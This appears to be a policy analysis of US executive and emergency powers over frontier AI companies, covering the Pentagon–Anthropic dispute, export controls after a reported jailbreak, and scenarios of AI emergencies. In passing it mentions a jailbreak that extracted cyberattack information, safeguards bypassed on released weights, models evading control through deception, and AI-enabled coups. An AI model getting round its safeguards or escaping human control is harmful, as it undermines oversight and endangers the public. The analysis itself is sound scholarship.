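Biden first applied the Defense Production Act to frontier AI developers in his executive order of October 2023, mainly in response to dangers from the technology. The order covered models that could help people make biological or nuclear weapons or carry out powerful cyberattacks, or that could evade human control through deception. Any company training a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations had to report its plans, its security measures and the results of its safety tests. The order relied on the Act's power to demand information, which let the government find out what a company was doing but not stop it. Critics objected that Congress had meant this power for surveys of industrial capacity. The Commerce Department proposed a detailed reporting rule in September 2024, but Trump revoked the order in January 2025 before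 any such rule took effect.

### The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon and was the first frontier AI developer on its classified networks. The company refused to allow its models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. In early 2026 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, demanded that Anthropic permit "all lawful use".

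Anthropic and the Pentagon both accepted the framing of AI as a race. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* of the "existential importance" of using AI to defend democracies against autocratic rivals. The two sides disagreed about who should set the limits on its use. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* records Anthropic's position that Claude was not ready for safe use in mass surveillance or in weapons without human involvement. The Pentagon denied any interest in either use, but maintained that it, rather than a private company, must decide what its AI tools can safely do.

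Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5:01 p.m. that Friday. A senior official said Hegseth would otherwise invoke the Defense Production Act and make Anthropic serve the Pentagon "regardless of if they want to or not" (Copp and Duncan, *Hegseth threatens to force AI firm to share tech, escalating Anthropic standoff*). Hegseth also threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk, which normally applies to suppliers whose products an enemy might sabotage.

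Title I was the most likely legal basis for the first threat, but lawyers doubted that it gave the government that much power. A company can object to an order for something it does not already make, or to unreasonable terms. Joel Dodge, an expert on industrial policy at Vanderbilt University, told the Associated Press that no government had used the Act to make a company supply a product the company considered unsafe, or to dictate a company's terms of service. Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei called the two threats "inherently contradictory" because one treated Claude as essential to national security and the other treated it as a danger to national security.

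On 26 February Amodei said that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. By then the Pentagon's spokesman had stopped mentioning the DPA and was threatening only to end the contract and apply the label. On 27 February Trump and Hegseth announced that they would remove Anthropic from the government's supply chain. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, Hegseth formally determined on 3 March that Claude was a significant supply-chain risk and that an "urgent national security interest" required immediate action. The Pentagon had 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, and its contractors could not use them on Pentagon work.

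Hegseth had used two procurement laws, and Anthropic challenged his use of each in a different court. Anthropic won the first case, in which a California judge provisionally blocked the designation in March and set it aside in August. The law in that case concerns the risk that "an adversary" might sabotage or subvert a system, and she found that openly enforcing a contract did not count. She also ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public statements. She thought the Pentagon's conduct was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage, because it had kept negotiating with the company after branding it a danger and had even said they were close to a deal.

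The challenge to the ban under the other law went to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., which refused in April to suspend the ban while it heard the case. The war with Iran had begun within days of the dispute. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed financial harm to one company against interference with the military's choice of AI "during an active military conflict". On 25 September they ruled two to one for the government. This law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation, whatever the motive. It also found that the ban resulted from the failed contract talks, not from Anthropic's views on safety.

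Judges thus reached opposite results on much the same facts under two statutes. The comparison is imperfect because different judges also disagreed about the Constitution. Still, it fits the tariff ruling, where the outcome depended on how broadly Congress had written the law. Judge Karen Henderson warned in dissent that the government could now treat any contractor as a risk if it enforces lawful restrictions that officials dislike. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) whether the same reasoning would cover a cloud company that cuts off a customer for not paying.

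The Pentagon has a fair point that voters can hold an elected government responsible for military decisions, and that a supplier's software should not refuse a lawful task during an operation. But it could have addressed that concern by ending the contract and buying from one of Anthropic's competitors. The designation also covered other companies' use of Claude in defence work. The majority answered that ending the contract for the same stated reasons would have hurt Anthropic's reputation just as much, and that Hegseth could choose a clean break over a slow review of each system.

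On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). A think tank aligned with Trump has taken the government's side, citing Anthropic's own statements about the threat that frontier AI poses to the world (Foretek, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*, 2026). A company that describes its product as dangerous gives the executive an argument for controlling that product, even if the company wanted Congress to set the limits.

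### Export controls and the Super Intelligence Force

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its new Mythos model to selected organizations because it was so good at finding weaknesses in software. Trump responded to such models on 2 June with an order on AI and cybersecurity. As Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* explains, the order invited developers to give the government access to powerful new models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received them. The scheme was voluntary, and the order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. But within a week Heath (2026) warned in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* that it rested on broad executive discretion and bypassed ordinary rulemaking and accountability.

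A week after the order, Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with added safeguards for public use. Amazon's chief executive reportedly told White House officials that his staff had found a jailbreak, a way to make the model ignore its safeguards, and had obtained information about cyberattacks. Page (2026), in *Two Drinks with. . . The Trump Adviser Headed to OpenAI*, reports that Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. The letter barred all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to Mondaq's *License To Model*, and it switched the models off for everyone.

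Americans were still formally allowed to use the two models, but Froman calls the result a de facto ban in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*. The models were offline worldwide for 18 days, according to Rasser (2026) in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*.

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for particular exports. ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* explains that the department can also treat access by a foreigner inside the country as an export. The power comes mainly from the permanent export law of 2018, so it requires no declared emergency, public rule or vote. That law also exempts the department's decisions from the usual statute on judicial review of agencies, though a company can still bring a constitutional claim. Outsiders could not judge whether the jailbreak was a serious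 danger, because the government published neither the letter nor its evidence at the time.

Four months later Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, presented the episode as a warning, telling The Information that export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line. According to Stan (2026), in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*, he said that Anthropic had refused to withdraw a jailbroken model and was under export controls within two hours. He also mentioned enforcement by the Justice Department. Michael had opposed government ownership of AI companies in September and preferred punishing unsafe products to regulating them in advance. A published rule also limits the officials who enforce it, and Michael's threat came with no rule, so his approach may not be as light as it sounds.

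He cited old limits on exporting encryption as a precedent, but they are a weaker example than he implied. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that those limits violated free speech when applied to published source code. The full court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules before the court could rule again. Anthropic would have a harder free speech argument to make, since it sells access to a model whose inner workings it keeps secret.

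Michael is also a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October 2026. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The other vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Trump told the group to keep America ahead in "super intelligence", his preferred name for AI, and to protect Americans' interests. In Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026), Clayton calls the risk of not being first "high" and says being first would help the country deal with the other risks.

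The Super Intelligence Force must report to President Trump within 120 days. Its charter, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, includes the question of whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches and jailbreaks. Trump gave the force no stated power to enforce anything, including the voluntary safety accord that six companies had signed with him on 29 September, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*. Creating the force changed no law, but it put intelligence and defence officials in charge of relations with the companies. Some of those officials already held powers that the force lacks.

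The administration's voluntary framework for frontier models has become harder to describe as voluntary. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls it a "de facto" licensing system and notes that it was still unpublished in October. A developer that declines to take part does so knowing what happened to Fable 5. Congress has not voted on the framework, although it did vote on Section 215.

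### Warnings of catastrophe and appeals to Congress

Senator Bernie Sanders told the Senate on 2 December 2026 that AI was "a national emergency" and demanded immediate action from Congress. The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI to Be a "National Emergency"* introduces the speech as a call for Trump to act. In the passages it quotes, however, Sanders asks only Congress to act, and "Mr. President" is how senators address whoever is chairing the debate.

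In 2021 Senator Sanders co-sponsored a bill that would have required the president to declare a national emergency over climate change. On AI he has instead proposed a moratorium on new data centres and a system of public ownership. Supporters of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act also want Congress to pass a prohibition. But even a measure passed by Congress could concentrate power in the executive. Public ownership would greatly increase the state's power over AI, and whether the executive held that power would depend on who controlled the publicly owned systems.

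The Cato Institute accepted that Sanders had invoked no emergency powers but criticized his choice of words. It argued that calling ordinary progress an emergency could make people ignore a real one, such as a widespread cyberattack, and that requiring government approval for new technology would prevent benefits as well as harms. In the first argument, Cato assumes that no emergency exists yet, which Sanders disputes. But Cato has reason to worry about his wording, because if the public accepts that an emergency exists, a president could later use that acceptance for purposes Sanders would oppose.

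Trump, by contrast, has called some warnings about AI a "hoax" and a "scam", according to BOL News' *Pentagon's Emil Michael urges Trump administration to reject government stakes*. Emil Michael, a Pentagon official, has likewise criticized talk of human extinction as extreme. Their administration still imposed the June export controls because of a narrower fear about a model's hacking abilities.

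Some legislators have tried to write general rules without the language of emergency. In June 2026 a Republican and a Democrat in the House released a draft called the Great American AI Act. According to Mondaq's *Trump Administration And House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*, the draft would override state laws on AI model development for three years, unless Congress renewed the override. This would do part of what Trump wanted from his order against state laws, but it would be passed by a vote in Congress and have a sunset clause.

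### Other powers over AI companies

*Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that Washington must treat the security of frontier AI companies as a national responsibility rather than leave it to the companies. A president who agreed could turn to several older laws, but each is poorly suited to AI.

| Law | What it allows | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
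| IEEPA (1977) | Blocking a company's dealings with foreigners | It exempts "informational materials", which might include a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model |
| Communications Act (1934) | Taking over or closing communications facilities in a war or threat of war | Congress wrote it for telephones and radio, and courts have not settled whether it reaches data centres |
| Invention Secrecy Act (1951) | Keeping the contents of a patent application secret | It does not reach a company that keeps its methods as trade secrets and files no patent |
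| Atomic Energy Act (1954) | Applying the "born secret" rule, perhaps even to nuclear data that a model produces | It covers only nuclear information, and the free-speech question from 1979 remains open |

These doubts would matter less in the first days of a crisis. A company that receives an order has to decide at once whether to obey, and Anthropic obeyed the June letter within hours. A court might find such an order unlawful months later, after the government had gotten what it wanted.

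### Britain, the European Union and India

Other democracies also have laws that governments could use in an AI crisis. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make emergency regulations if an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, for example by cutting off power or communications. An attack by an AI system could qualify. Parliament must approve the regulations within seven days, and they lapse after 30 days. Ministers made no such regulations even during the Covid-19 pandemic, relying instead on ordinary public health law and a new statute.

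The European Union has put similar powers into regular legislation. Its AI Act sets extra duties for companies whose models pose "systemic risk", and it presumes such a risk when a company trains a model with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. Since August 2026, the European Commission, the Union's executive, has been able to require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Such an order could have the same result as the American letter of June, but legislators debated and published the rules beforehand, and a company can challenge the Commission in the Union's courts. The Union's Chips Act of 2023 contains a power much like Title I of the DPA. It lets the Commission make chip manufacturers give priority to certain orders, but only after national governments have voted to declare a supply crisis.

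American measures also affect people who cannot vote in the United States. After the June export controls, Mint's *AI in the grip of state control?* told Indian readers that Washington now treated AI models as strategic assets, as it already did advanced chips. The controls applied to users in allied countries and to foreign researchers at American companies. Congress and the courts have less reason to protect these groups than to protect voters. David Cole made a similar argument about detention after 2001.

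### Which claims accompanied which actions

Presidents have taken executive action on AI both to compete in a race and to counter dangers from the technology itself. They cited the race for the energy emergency, the Genesis Mission and the order against state laws. Warnings of catastrophe have accompanied calls for legislation, such as Sanders's proposals, but presidents also used the 2023 reporting rule and the June 2026 export controls against dangers from the technology. The June controls were the harshest measure so far, and they came from an administration that mocks warnings of catastrophe.

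Officials have used compulsory powers to address specific dangers such as cyberattacks, foreign access or an unreliable supplier, but none of the American measures rested on a stated belief that AI could end humanity. The people who state that belief most openly have mostly been outside the executive branch, so they may have appealed to Congress only because they lacked executive powers. Within the government, Biden's order came closest to describing AI as a potential catastrophe, since it mentioned models that escape human control, but he asked companies only for information.

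Nearly all of these dozen or so events are American, and most happened under one president, who also used emergency authority much more often than his predecessors in unrelated fields such as trade. The two harshest measures both hit Anthropic, which had publicly defied the administration, so some of what looks like a response to AI may be a response to that company. Leicht observes in *Locked Down* that officials often half-reverse such moves but that "something usually sticks", which is a small example of the ratchet effect. The evidence so far is mixed, since Trump cancelled Biden's reporting rule and the government let Fable 5 return after 18 days, but the ban on Anthropic's products in defence work and the investment controls remain.

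The investment controls were the only one of these measures that Congress voted into law before December 2026. The supply-chain ban and the export letter rested on permanent statutes with no annual renewal, so a reform that ended national emergencies after 30 days unless Congress voted to continue them would not have affected either.

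## Arguments and scenarios: would an AI emergency concentrate power?

No democracy has yet been through an AI disaster comparable to Pearl Harbor or the attacks of September 2001. The measures of 2025 and 2026 responded to much smaller events, so any claim about what a serious AI emergency would do to a democracy is a forecast. Several lawyers and AI researchers expect such an emergency to shift power to the executive, or to whoever controls the most capable AI systems.

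### Fast threats with no clear end

Rozenshtein (2025) argues in *The Unitary Artificial Executive* that emergencies used to be self-limiting because wars and crises ended, and presidents then had less reason to claim extra powers. Rozenshtein, a law professor who once worked in the Justice Department's National Security Division, thinks AI will remove this limit. He expects AI to help attackers more than defenders, which would leave the country under a permanent threat.

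In Rozenshtein's example, a foreign enemy uses AI to attack the power grid, the banks or the water supply. Within hours the president invokes IEEPA, the Defense Production Act and the presidency's constitutional powers. Government AI systems start monitoring network traffic and screening payments. The attack may be over in 48 hours, but the monitoring stays in place, ready for the next emergency. Rozenshtein expects little resistance, because the president can finish acting before Congress reacts, classification hides the details, and courts usually defer on national security.

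His account of the past is the weakest part of his argument. He counts more than 40 national emergencies in force, some of them decades old, so the problem of unending emergencies predates AI. He also gave Trump's tariffs as an example of emergency power, but the Supreme Court ruled against them four months after his lecture. His claim about attackers is uncertain too. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) focuses on how AI could do harm but mentions that it might strengthen cyber defence more than cyberattack.

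Speed may even move power away from the president. In another of Rozenshtein's examples, a military AI system detects a foreign probe of the electricity grid at 3:47 a.m. It chooses a counterattack under rules that officials approved in advance, and within three minutes it has disrupted the foreign army's networks. An officer learns of the operation at 3:51, the president hears of it over breakfast, and the leaders of Congress find out from the news. Both the president and Congress have lost control here. The real decisions were made in advance, when the rules were set, and Congress had time to vote on those rules.

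A lasting danger makes it harder to hand powers back, because no surrender or last infection marks the moment to do it. Powers can still lapse, as Section 215 did in 2020 even though terrorism continued. But when the danger has no end, handing back a power depends on an expiry date, a scandal or a quarrel between politicians, and none of these is reliable.

### Orders that nobody refuses

Rulers need people to pay taxes, staff offices, fight and carry out orders, and people can refuse. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) treats this dependence as a main reason why states serve their citizens. Even a dictator has to keep enough people cooperating. States that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and can ignore them more. If AI came to produce most of the taxable wealth and run much of the police and army, other governments could become like oil states.

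Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, apply similar reasoning to a small group that wants to seize power. They note in the summary that even dictators now rely on soldiers and civil servants, whom AI systems could replace. Senior officials or company leaders might also have sole access to systems that surpass people at designing weapons, planning and hacking. *How AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power* (Wiblin, 2025), an interview with Davidson, describes how an elected leader could use AI to dismantle checks and balances without putting soldiers in the streets. Emergency powers would be a convenient place for such a leader to start.

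Lawfare's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, by a group of legal scholars, adds that AI systems will not leak secrets unless somebody designs them to. The public learned of the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib and of the NSA's telephone programme because insiders talked. AI agents might also finish an unlawful operation before a judge could block it, leaving the victims to seek compensation afterwards.

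These arguments have mixed historical support. AI would remove the check that people provide when they hesitate or refuse to carry out orders, and that check has sometimes been decisive but has often failed. Hesitation among South Korean soldiers helped the National Assembly meet and end martial law in 2024, but no refusal stopped the US Army from removing Japanese Americans from the West Coast in 1942.

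Designers also choose how obedient an AI system is. The legal scholars ask whether government AI systems could report abuses to Congress or comply automatically with court orders. Davidson told Gultasli, in *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, that systems that replace officials must not obey every instruction. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was partly about who decides what an AI system may refuse, and an emergency would strengthen the government's position in such a dispute.

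Nobody knows how soon AI could replace enough soldiers and officials for this to matter. Until then, the argument applies mainly to surveillance, paperwork and hacking, where software already does much of the work. Kulveit and colleagues also worry that power will pass to the AI systems, which would weaken presidents along with everyone else.

### A race to defend democracy

Supporters of a national race to superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks, usually want to protect democracy from China. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the premises of that case and argue that the race would endanger democracy at home:

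1. The race makes sense only if the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, large enough to overcome even a nuclear deterrent.
2. A system that could defeat foreign armies would also give the people who control it an advantage over everyone else in their own country.
3. Those people would be few. They might be one company, one project leader or one part of the national security establishment.
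4. A race requires speed and secrecy, so the public would have no part in deciding how to limit them.
5. Democracy would then depend on the goodwill and competence of the people in control.

Katzke and Futerman assume the decisive advantage without arguing for it. If AI improved armies gradually, rivals could keep up, and neither the race nor the danger at home would follow in this form. Supporters of the race cannot raise this objection, because their own case depends on the same assumption. The precedent of the atomic bomb should reassure them only a little, because the bomb was of little use in domestic politics, whereas a superintelligent system could help a president win votes and silence critics.

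Another of their examples shows how race framing can prevail in a government that also believes the warnings of catastrophe. Suppose American leaders see a 10 percent chance of losing control of superintelligence if they build it, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if they do not. If they consider the two outcomes equally bad, they will build it. Inspections that cut the chance of China building it to below 10 percent would reverse the decision. Katzke and Futerman therefore think both countries would prefer restraint if each could check what the other was doing.

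### Surveillance to prevent catastrophe

In *The vulnerable world hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the best-known argument for greater state power against dangerous technology. He asks what would happen if technology reached a level at which the devastation of civilization became almost certain by default. In one thought experiment, anyone can make a nuclear weapon at home from common materials. Ordinary policing would then fail because it mostly catches people afterwards. Bostrom concludes that a general solution would need far stronger preventive policing, as well as global governance to restrain states.

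He presents this as one reason for such powers that other reasons might outweigh. He writes, in a passage quoted in a discussion of *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, that the strength of this reason is "roughly proportional" to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He also discusses the risks of surveillance, so he does not ignore tyranny.

*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, an essay critical of his argument, objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. But if even one person in 100 million did, there would be about 80 such people, which may be enough. The essay's other objection, that technological development need not continue, is stronger. A state that can stop a dangerous technology at its source does not need to watch everyone who might misuse it. For AI, this could mean controlling a handful of developers and their data centres, provided they have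 not already released the dangerous models to the public.

Luke Kemp, a Cambridge researcher who studies societal collapse, has criticized such proposals. He describes a "stomp reflex", the tendency of governments to grab power when disaster threatens, and warns that powers meant to prevent one catastrophe could produce another. His warning fits India in 1975 and Hungary after 2020. It fits less well with the quick recoveries that Bjørnskov and Voigt found after many emergencies, so "reflex" may be too strong a word. But Bostrom's surveillance would have to continue for as long as the technology existed, and a government that abused the surveillance could use it to find its opponents.

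### Reasons to expect less concentration, or to accept some

A claim that survival is at stake needs an audience that accepts it, and American leaders, including Trump and Sanders, disagree about the danger from AI. No proposal for sweeping power over AI has close to the support the Patriot Act had in 2001. Threats to humanity as a whole may be especially hard to securitize. Katzke and Futerman cite the political scientist Nathan Sears, who studied why states fail to treat such threats as matters of survival and linked this failure to great-power rivalry.

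Disagreement offers less protection when AI is framed as an arms race with China. Rozenshtein describes the threat from China as the one thing Republicans and Democrats agree on, and he thinks an AI arms race could become a permanent emergency. A disaster could also end the disagreement within days.

Catastrophe framing also lacks a foreign attacker or an unpopular minority to blame. Internment and much of the detention after 2001 fell on people with little political influence, whereas the obvious targets of a crackdown on dangerous AI are rich companies with good lawyers. Anthropic has fought the government in two courts. Race framing does give people someone to suspect. Under the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that ran from 2018 to 2022, the Justice Department charged several scientists of Chinese descent in cases that later collapsed.

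Companies also know more about AI than the government does. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, expect employees of AI companies to be among the first to notice a danger. A junior official who heard about it might not know whom to tell, and a senior one might not understand why it mattered. The government's lack of knowledge weakens Posner and Vermeule's case for deferring to the executive. It also makes the executive depend on the companies' cooperation, which is a check on executive power. That check may be temporary, since a government can hire experts or bring a company's staff into a national project.

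If the executive stays weak, AI companies may keep the power, and voters cannot remove them. Davidson told Gultasli that a few hundred or a few thousand people might control an enormously powerful technology, and that a chief executive could direct millions of AI systems to gain political power. Wasil and colleagues include a coup by an AI developer among their scenarios. Bales describes how a weak state could lead to a tyrannical one. Unemployment, cyberattacks and disinformation might exhaust a government while wealthy people insulated from the harm do little, and an authoritarian coup might follow.

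On this view, letting officials inspect developers and stop a dangerous project could spread power more widely. The legal scholars writing in Lawfare also do not see a more capable executive as a problem in itself. But this reasoning justifies only powers like these, which let officials stop a company without possessing its model. A government that takes over the model gains everything that made the company dangerous.

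Preparation might limit the damage too. Wasil and colleagues noted in 2024 that the federal government's National Preparedness Report did not mention risks from AI. They recommend auditors inside AI companies, regular interviews with staff, an office that forecasts dangerous capabilities, written plans with clear triggers, and drills. They want a fast and effective response, but a plan could also protect liberty, because officials without one may improvise something worse, as they did with the camps of 1942.

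Planning for an emergency in advance can also threaten liberty. Officials had wanted parts of the Patriot Act for years before it passed. An advance plan protects liberty only if it limits the government's powers as well as listing them.

### How far the older cases resemble AI

The table compares three American cases with the two ways of describing the threat from AI.

| | Internment | Laws after 2001 | Nuclear weapons | Race framing | Catastrophe framing |
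|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden event | Pearl Harbor | September 2001 | World war, then Soviet rivalry | None yet | None yet on a large scale |
| Identifiable target | Japanese Americans | Mostly foreign Muslims | Scientists of doubtful loyalty | China, foreign researchers | Developers, perhaps users |
| Secrecy | High | High | Very high, by law | High, and likely to grow | High inside companies, though warnings are public |
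| Private control | Little | Phone and internet companies | Almost none at first | Extensive | Extensive |
| Natural end | End of the war | None | None | None | None |

A sudden event seems to affect when power shifts more than how long the shift lasts. Congress made atomic secrecy permanent a year after the war, without a new attack. A more important similarity to AI is that some of these threats had no natural end. This distinguishes the detention and nuclear powers, which remain, from the camps, which closed soon after the war. Three cases cannot prove that this is why the powers lasted, especially since nuclear weapons were also the most secret, which may be another reason.

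Secrecy lets officials make weak claims without anyone checking them. The truth about internment and the telephone programme took years to emerge. AI developers already hide their methods from competitors. If the government classified the same information, Congress and the courts would have even less evidence for judging officials' claims.

The greatest difference between AI and nuclear weapons is that private companies control AI, but how much this restrains the executive depends on what the government wants from them. Steel companies fought Truman's seizure of their mills, while telephone companies gave the government their customers' records for years. AI companies may likewise fight a seizure of their models but resist government monitoring of their users much less.

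Internment is a weaker parallel than the others. Suspicion of foreign researchers could ruin careers, but neither framing implies confining a whole population.

### Scenario: a rival's breakthrough

Suppose American intelligence agencies report that a Chinese laboratory has automated most of its AI research and that its systems are improving every week. The evidence would probably be secret and ambiguous. Davidson told Gultasli that progress through better software needs no new chips or buildings, so outsiders could easily miss it. They could also imagine progress that had not happened. In the late 1950s, American politicians warned of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, and satellite photographs later showed that the United States was ahead.

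The president could respond without declaring a new emergency. Officials could use the Defense Production Act to give chosen developers priority access to chips, use export controls to restrict foreign access to their models, and classify the research. In a related scenario, in which AI research accelerates dangerously inside an American company, Wasil and colleagues think the government would probably nationalize advanced AI development. Congress would still have some influence, because a project on that scale needs funding and *Youngstown* makes it risky for a president to seize companies without a law authorizing it.

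Foreign researchers would probably lose their access first. Developers outside the chosen project might lose their supply of chips, and states might lose the power to delay data centres. Scientists who urged caution could lose their security clearances, as Oppenheimer did.

Davidson thinks AI could make political crises unfold ten times faster. A two-week debate in Congress would then be as long a delay, relative to events, as a twenty-week debate is now. He calls giving power to one trusted leader "an extremely dangerous path" and would rather use AI to help democratic governments consult and negotiate faster. If events moved at their present pace, a race would last for months or years, and Congress could vote on each new power.

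In this scenario the government has no clear point at which to stop, because the United States must keep going whether it is behind or ahead. Even discovering that the alarm was false might change little once the project had its own staff, money and secrets. The clearest way to end the race is a treaty with inspections. Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could tell a superintelligence project from ordinary civilian AI, but that would be difficult if most of the progress came from software, as Davidson fears.

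### Scenario: a mass-casualty incident

Wasil and colleagues imagine a company that publishes the weights of a model with dangerous biological knowledge. Within a few months, someone finds a cheap way around its safeguards. Suppose a terrorist then uses the model to make a pathogen that kills thousands of people.

Everyone would see the deaths, but proving the model's role could take much longer. After the anthrax letters of 2001, the FBI spent years pursuing the wrong man and did not publicly identify its final suspect until 2008. A president would have to act long before investigators could show how much AI had helped, and might blame AI too readily.

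Governors and health officials could restrict movement, as they did during the pandemic, and the federal government could press developers to withdraw similar models. But nobody can recall weights that are already public. Authorities would therefore shift their attention from the company to anyone who might have a copy, and police would want records of downloads, cloud computing accounts and purchases of synthetic DNA. This would be a step towards Bostrom's preventive policing and would affect far more people than an order to one developer.

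Biologists, independent programmers and any group the attacker belonged to would be the most likely targets. Most voters would not belong to any of these groups, so they would find the measures easier to accept.

The health restrictions could end when the deaths stopped, as most did after the pandemic. But the copies of the model would remain, and officials could cite them for years as a reason to keep monitoring people. An expiry date would therefore matter more for the surveillance than for the quarantine. If the terrorist had used a model that ran only on a company's own servers, the company could have switched it off, and the government would have had a much weaker case for monitoring the public.

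If the model came from a Chinese company, the president could present the attack as part of the race with China and claim the powers in both scenarios.
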